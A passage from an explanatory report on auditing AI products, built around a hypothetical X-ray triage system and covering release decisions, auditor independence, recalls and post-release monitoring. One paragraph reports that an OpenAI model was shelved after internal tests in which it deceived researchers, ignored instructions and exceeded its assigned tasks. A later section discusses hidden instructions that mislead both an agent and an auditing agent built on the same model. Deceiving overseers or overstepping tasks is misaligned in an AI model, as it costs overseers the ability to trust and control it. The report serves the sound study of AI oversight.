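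The main difficulties were organisational. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager said that his team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company responded with a list of examples showing that the rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. The list was practical, but the company still had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to select projects. That is a serious weakness, because a department could leave out its most questionable project.

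Departments also understood risk differently, with researchers thinking of patients and sales staff thinking of money and contracts. Neither the company nor its auditors could fully see the training data for products from outside suppliers. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company with stricter rules for its own systems may outsource sensitive projects. Communication was also slow, and when the audit took place some staff had still not heard of the document that explained the principles.

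Measuring success was also hard. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi found these discussions the most productive part of the audit. They also report that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, but they did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. Some of the company's staff also helped write a companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024). Given these ties, the favourable findings need independent confirmation, but the findings about difficulties are fairly credible because a sponsor has little reason to invent them.

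### Vague principles, publicity and scores

An auditor can check a single product against ethical principles if the provider publishes specific criteria before the test. The X-ray provider's limit of 3 percentage points, for example, is clear enough for a product to fail it. Critics say that ethical principles are too vague to audit, and this is a good objection to auditing a company's general principles. AstraZeneca's explanation of "fair", for instance, promises to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", which almost any dataset could satisfy. Verma and colleagues make a similar complaint about the abstract principles in AI regulation, which organisations and auditors cannot easily put into practice.

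Most auditors lack established methods. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed publications on audits of whole AI systems and found that over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the publications did not specify who the auditor should be.

A more damaging criticism is that providers choose lenient criteria and use the audit as publicity. The conflict between fairness measures makes this easy. In the hospital where one mark in five is right for both sexes, the provider could truthfully advertise software that is "equally reliable for men and women" without mentioning that men have twice the false alarm rate. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for analysing DNA evidence, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. It examines how a badly designed standard can contribute,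 since an audit may comply with the standard without achieving what the standard's writers wanted. Critics have made the same point about New York's law on hiring tools.

Mökander cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Comfort is harmless if the facts justify it, but outsiders can judge that only if they see the findings. Schiff and colleagues found that ethics audits rarely include robust external reporting. The AstraZeneca audit was meant for internal decision-makers, although the company also expected its principles to strengthen its brand. *Outsider Oversight* criticises lawmakers for relying on audits that companies commission, carry out, pay for and control.

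Published criteria help here too, provided that the company does not choose them alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI companies, proposes that auditors define the criteria themselves and disclose financial ties, and that standard contract terms stop companies from choosing an auditor because it is likely to be lenient. These rules would also suit smaller providers, but someone has to enforce them. According to the ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025), clients judge auditors mainly by reputation, and companies decide whether auditors get access to their models. Until the law changes this, a large customer such as a hospital group can refuse to buy a product unless the full findings are published.

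The last criticism is that a total score hides value judgements in its weights, although it is convenient for a buyer who has to compare ten products. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that shows fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency and other areas side by side. It also describes questionnaires that produce a numerical risk score, including one from the Canadian government. Suppose a product scores 40 for fairness, 95 for privacy and 90 for transparency, and needs an average of 70 to pass. With equal weights it scores 75 and passes. If fairness counts twice, the same product scores about 66 and fails.

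A total score also lets good privacy offset discrimination, even though good privacy does little for the people discriminated against. The Fraunhofer catalogue avoids this by ruling out a favourable verdict if the risk in any important area is unacceptable. Instead of giving a total, an auditor can report each area separately, with reasons and any objections from the people consulted. Readers then need more time to compare products, but they can see which judgement they disagree with.

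Researchers still know little about whether all this makes products fairer. Deng and colleagues found that toolkits and guidelines have become more common, while training, management support and tools that fit a particular product have lagged behind. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments, so most of the evidence comes from what practitioners say about their work. To test the effect on fairness, researchers could randomly choose half of a company's comparable projects for an ethics audit, then check whether error rates later differ less between groups of users in the audited projects than in the others.

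## Reaching a decision and keeping it valid after release

The checks on the X-ray software have produced a test report, a matrix of legal duties, a safety case and an ethics assessment. The provider now has to decide whether to release version 2.1, for which patients and under what conditions. An auditor who gives an opinion on that decision also has to state when it stops being valid, because the software, the hospitals and the patients will change.

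### From findings to a decision

The auditor grades the findings from every check as major or minor, as in the compliance check, and counts any that could lead to serious harm as major. Before release, the provider must correct the fault behind each major finding or restrict the product's use so that the fault does no harm.

| Finding | Grade | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects only 80 per cent of collapsed lungs on bedside images | Major | Exclude bedside images from version 2.1 |
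| The instructions give a sensitivity of 99 per cent for all machines | Major | Limit the figure to fixed machines |
| Sensitivity is 3.1 percentage points lower for women; the limit is 3 | Major | Test again with more images of women, and retrain if the gap remains |
| Every hospital has the same maintenance password | Major | Issue separate passwords and repeat the break-in test |
| A sound test report lacks a signature | Minor | Sign it within a month |

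The responses affect each other. Once version 2.1 covers only fixed machines, 99 per cent is the right figure to give in the instructions. If the developers retrain the model to close the gap for women, they create a new version that the existing tests don't cover.

Restricting the use is quicker than improving the model, but if the provider excludes bedside images, they no longer move up the reading queue, while marked images from other patients still overtake them. The restriction is defensible only if the hospital has another way to read bedside images early, such as a separate list for the on-call radiologist.

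The provider then has to judge the total residual risk. Suppose it estimates that, in a hospital where fixed machines image 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, missed cases cause 0.6 serious harms a year, marks that radiologists act on too late cause 0.3, and breakdowns cause 0.2. Each figure is below the provider's limit of one harm a year, but they total 1.1. The provider could reduce the harm from late responses by having the software sound a reminder when nobody has opened a marked image. The total excludes harm from attacks, so repairing known security weaknesses is a separate condition of release.

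Finally, the decision has to state exactly what it covers. Under the EU's former directive on medical devices, a design certificate had to contain the conclusions of the examination, the conditions of validity, the data needed to identify the approved design and, where appropriate, the intended purpose. The decision on the X-ray software might cover version 2.1 with its fixed threshold, used on frontal X-rays of adults from fixed machines, in hospitals where radiologists read every image and the limit on overtaking is switched on. A hospital that switches off the limit is then outside the approval, even though it uses the same model.

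Benbouzid and colleagues want a justified go or no-go decision at each critical phase of development, with clear responsibility for each decision. Deciding at each phase helps because a team that has spent two years on a product will find it hard to consider stopping for the first time in the week before release.

### Three results instead of one score

As with the ethics scores, an average of the three results can hide a serious fault. If the software gets 97 points for performance and 95 for compliance, but only 45 for trustworthiness because of the shared password, it averages 79 and passes a threshold of 70. Yet anyone who learns the password could stop the software from marking images in every hospital. Reporting only the lowest score would keep the average from hiding the fault, but a buyer would not know what to ask the provider to repair.

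The three results can differ in ways that call for different remedies.

| Pattern | X-ray case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Performs but does not comply | The software exceeds its minimum sensitivity but keeps no logs, so nobody can reconstruct why a patient waited | Add logging; check that it does not slow the scoring |
| Complies but performs poorly | The file is complete, but the provider tested on images from one hospital; a random sample from ten hospitals gives a sensitivity of 88 per cent | Improve the model and test it on a new sample |
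| Passes both but fails on trustworthiness | Managers have halved the night shift since buying the software, so patients with severe pneumonia wait two hours | Make minimum staffing a condition of use |

GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model that OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, seems to be a real example of the third pattern. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite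 meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

An average would have let the model's greater ability offset some of its misconduct, when in use that ability would more likely have made the misconduct worse, because a model that can work alone for longer can do more damage when it goes beyond its task. The case also shows that an internal check can stop a release. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders cannot infer from the cancellation how strict the standard is.

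### One investigation, three conclusions

A single investigation can produce separate results. If three teams work independently, each will ask for the same test report and interview the same engineers. They may also miss hazards that arise where their subjects interact. For example, a safety team might approve an input check that uses the date of birth to reject children's X-rays, while a data protection team has the hospital delete dates of birth from image files before scoring. Each team's work is sound on its own, but without the dates the software accepts children's X-rays.

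Vadlamani and colleagues sort audits of products in use into six categories, taken from a report by the US standards institute NIST, and note that the categories interact. The way people use a system can cause a safety failure, and a fault may come from the connection between two working parts. A joint team with a shared list of hazards is more likely to notice such problems. But one persuasive member or one mistaken assumption can influence all three of the team's conclusions. The team can guard against this by collecting evidence together but having a different person sign each conclusion.

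### The auditor's competence, access and independence

The former device directive required at least one member of an assessment team to have experience assessing the technology concerned. One such person would not be enough for the X-ray software, because a statistician can judge the sample but not whether a faint line is a collapsed lung, and a radiologist may not notice that the developers tested ten versions. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which skills are necessary while planning the audit.

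Access to a system also varies. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that internal teams can usually see all of it, commissioned auditors part of it, and outside researchers only its inputs and outputs. Users have the least access but may be the first to encounter a failure that did not occur in testing. An audit contract should therefore give the auditor access to raw results and failed tests, and the right to speak to hospitals without the provider present.

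#### The PIP breast implants

Access does little good if the auditor does not use it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants with defective gel between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland, which is separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, as the notified body to assess its quality system.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) reports that TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for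 €40,000. She argued that an inspection of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive did not impose a general obligation on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to be alert, and to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that a notified body's work serves to protect patients, but leaves the conditions for liability to national law.

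This rule is weak because an auditor who looks only at prepared documents is unlikely to find the evidence that would trigger the duty. French courts were stricter. In 2021 an appeals court ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate more than 13,000 women. It held that the company should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). In 2024 France's highest civil court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

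*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) now requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits of manufacturers and to check sampled devices against the technical documentation.

An auditor of AI products can use invoices to look for unreported tests. Suppose the X-ray provider reports a single test, for which two radiologists labelled 20,000 images, but the radiologists billed for 100,000. The auditor should ask whether the other 80,000 belonged to tests that the software failed. To check that hospitals use the version that was tested, the auditor can obtain a copy from a hospital, not from the provider, and compare its checksum with that of the version the testers examined. A checksum is a short code computed from the files, and it will differ if anyone has changed them.

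#### Auditors that share a model with the product

Auditors increasingly use AI agents, which creates a new kind of dependence. Suppose an auditor uses an agent to check a hospital's booking agent, and both run on the same language model. A hidden instruction that misdirects the booking agent will probably misdirect the auditor's agent too, even if the auditor has no financial ties to the company it audits.

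*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first covers who controls the auditor, from self-review (0) to an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays (3). The second covers shared technology, from the same model and tools (0) to no shared learned component (3). The third covers how well the evidence resists tampering, from the agent's own account (0) to records that even the provider cannot fabricate unnoticed (3). The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor that uses the audited product's own model gets 0 even if a regulator appointed it.

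A formula shows why sharing matters. If the product and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, then

probability that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 10 per cent, both miss 1 per cent of faults if their misses are unrelated, 5.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent if ρ is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Using more agents helps less than one might expect. The number of independent opinions that n agents provide is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), which never exceeds two if ρ is 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes.

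They also calculate how often different audits would find and report a hidden instruction that the audited agent had missed.

| Audit | Found and reported |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 5.9% |
| External firm, same model family | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, tamper-proof evidence | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, tamper-proof evidence | 77.3% |

These figures are based on assumptions, not measurements. They assume that 90 per cent of an auditor's misses have the same cause as the product's if both use the same model family, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds. If the team reported only 10 per cent, the internal team with different technology would do no better than the external firm with the same model.

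The proposal is still useful because it draws attention to something that a declaration of financial independence leaves out. Its single grade is less convincing because it combines scores that are not comparable, such as a 2 for control and a 2 for technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that moving a boundary on one scale would change grades even if the audit stayed the same, so an auditor should publish all three scores. They also point out that a record can be authentic but incomplete. For the X-ray software, a tamper-proof log of scored images would omit any images that never reached the software.

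### What makes a result expire

An audit result applies to the product and conditions that the auditor examined. If either changes, the result can become invalid without anyone noticing, because the product's displayed name stays the same.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developers retrain the model on recent images | Performance, stress and fairness tests |
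| Silent update by a supplier | A new image library rounds brightness values differently | Scoring of a fixed set of images; full tests if scores change |
| Changed inputs | A hospital buys new X-ray machines | A test on images from those machines |
| New use | Doctors use unmarked images to rule out a collapsed lung | The risk analysis and everything that depends on it |

Silent updates are hardest to control in products that send requests to a language model on another company's servers, because the supplier may change the model without changing its name. The product's provider can ask for a fixed version and advance notice in the contract, and run a set of test questions every day in case the supplier changes the model without notice. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to record the configuration actually running, since a package may silently load fewer safety rules than its version number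 implies.

### Early recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls show how often AI medical devices turn out to have faults after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 events. Seventy-nine events (43.4 per cent) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That route does not require prospective testing on people.

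The FDA's public summaries show whether a manufacturer reported a clinical test. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported test as for those with one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. For example, if 3.5 per cent of devices with a reported test were recalled, about 9 per cent of those without one would be.

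The study cannot show that clinical testing prevents recalls, because careful manufacturers may both test more and write better software. Some devices without a public report may still have been tested, and Lee and colleagues name the reliance on public reports as a limitation. They also had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022 and could not count faults that manufacturers fixed with an ordinary update. A recall does not necessarily mean that anyone was injured, and it may even be a sign of good monitoring. Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Good monitoring could help explain this difference, and Lee and colleagues suggest pressure from investors as a possible reason.

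A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. Lee and colleagues also counted tests on stored data as "clinical validation". Under a stricter definition, there would be hardly any validated devices to compare. HealthDay (2026) reports a later study in which only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. The recall figures still support testing products before sale and monitoring them closely in their first year, but they don't show how many recalls a good trial would have prevented.

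### Monitoring and thresholds

After release, the provider must check whether the product still performs as it did in the test. Schweighofer and colleagues list a lack of controls for changes in the data among the common faults they found in their audits. The X-ray provider can check performance because radiologists eventually read every image, and their reports show most of the cases that the software missed. A bank has a harder time because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

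The provider needs to decide how many missed cases in a month should trigger an investigation. In a hospital with 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, the software receives about 83 cases a month. At a sensitivity of 97 per cent, it misses an average of about 2.5 of them, but the number varies by chance. Suppose the provider investigates when there are seven or more.

| True sensitivity | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Chance of at least one alarm in a year |
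|---|---|---|
| 97%, as the safety case assumes | 1% | 14% |
| 95% | 12% | 79% |
| 90% | 74% | Over 99% |

The threshold detects a sharp decline quickly but may miss a slight one for months. A lower threshold would detect more declines, but with a limit of six misses, a product that still met its target would set off a false alarm in more than one year out of three. Combining data from several hospitals gives a clearer result but may hide a problem with one hospital's new machines.

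The provider can also monitor signals that don't require a diagnosis, such as the share of images the software marks. If that share suddenly rises from its usual 12 per cent to 25 per cent, the provider learns within days that something has changed. But a steady share does not prove that the software marks the right images.

Incident reports can show what the statistics leave out, such as a nurse's observation that the software returns a marked image to the ordinary queue after a phone call. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a hospital with ten reports may have more attentive staff than one with none. The provider should trace each report to a hazard in the risk management file, or add a new hazard if none matches.

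The provider should decide before release how it will respond to an alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues note that faults in a product already in use need to be fixed quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. The X-ray provider could return to the previous version, exclude the affected machines or switch the software off, and should test each option in advance.

### Changes approved in advance

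If every update needed a new approval, providers would postpone improvements. A provider can instead submit a plan that states which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. For the X-ray software, the plan might allow the developers to retrain the model once a year on new images from the same types of machine. Each new version would have to miss no more than 12 collapsed lungs in a fresh sample of 400. The provider would also report failed attempts, since repeated tests can produce a false pass. The plan would not cover a new intended purpose.

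The plan should compare each version with a fixed minimum. If it only required each version to be at most one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five permitted updates could reduce sensitivity from 97 to 92 per cent.

In the US, a 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise such a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. According to TechTarget, the guidance that the FDA finalised at the end of 2024 to simplify the approval of AI devices contains non-binding recommendations. An auditor should therefore examine the plan authorised for the product itself and check whether the provider's latest update stayed within it.

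### Repeat audits

A repeat audit can be scheduled in advance or triggered by an event. In the approach of Benbouzid and colleagues, auditors state in their report the criteria for the next audit, such as a fixed period or the product's use in a new social context. TÜV AUSTRIA uses a fixed schedule, with monitoring audits every year and recertification every three years. Its certificate covers only defined uses, and its scheme is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the X-ray model does.

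Yearly audits take place even if the provider reports no changes, but a fault that appears just after one may persist for a year. An audit after each important change comes sooner, but depends on the provider to recognise and report the change. A contract for the X-ray software could require both.

EU certificates for medical devices are valid for at most five years. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, would replace this limit with periodic reviews in most cases. The firm adds that the limit has contributed to bottlenecks, because many devices need full reassessment at about the same time. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warns that the proposal would also drop unannounced audits and reduce other checks, so problems could go undetected for longer. Its members earn money from audits, but the PIP case is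 a reason to take the warning about unannounced audits seriously. *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes a compromise in which the first certificate lasts up to five years and can become unlimited after a successful reassessment.

### Periodic audits and continuous assurance

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that periodic audits are too slow for products that change daily, because people reading documents cannot keep up with AI agents that write code, start copies of themselves and disappear after a task. They want software to test each control continuously, as companies already do in cybersecurity. The software counts each result as a success or a failure and combines the results into a current status for the product and the organisation.

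Monthly monitoring can reveal a fault much sooner than an annual audit. Suppose the sensitivity of the X-ray software falls from 97 to 90 per cent, which means 70 additional misses a year. If the provider can discover this only through an annual audit, the fault lasts six months on average and causes about 35 additional misses. With the monthly threshold of seven, the provider would notice in less than a month and a half on average, after about eight additional misses.

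Automated checks find only what they are programmed to look for. If a hospital stops reading images the product has not marked, nobody records the collapsed lungs it missed, so the number of known misses falls to zero. The monitoring display would show an improvement just as the product became dangerous. An auditor who spent a night in the reading room would notice within hours that these images were going unread.

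Combining hundreds of successes and failures into one status can also hide a serious failure, as an average can, unless that failure alone can turn the status red. Lupo and colleagues make a good start by letting a failed control invalidate the claim it supports. On a benchmark they designed themselves, they found that none of 13 existing frameworks was ready for continuous assurance, while their own reached the top level. Their demonstration with Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that the method can connect rules to evidence, but not that it prevents harm.

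Software is better than people at repeating the same checks, but worse at coming up with new ones. For the X-ray software, the provider can automate the monthly count of misses, the comparison of checksums and the alarm for unopened images. The annual auditor can then spend less time on these figures and more on interviews, unannounced visits and the monitoring itself. To test the monitoring, the auditor can feed it a month of archived data with ten known misses and see whether the alarm goes off and who responds.
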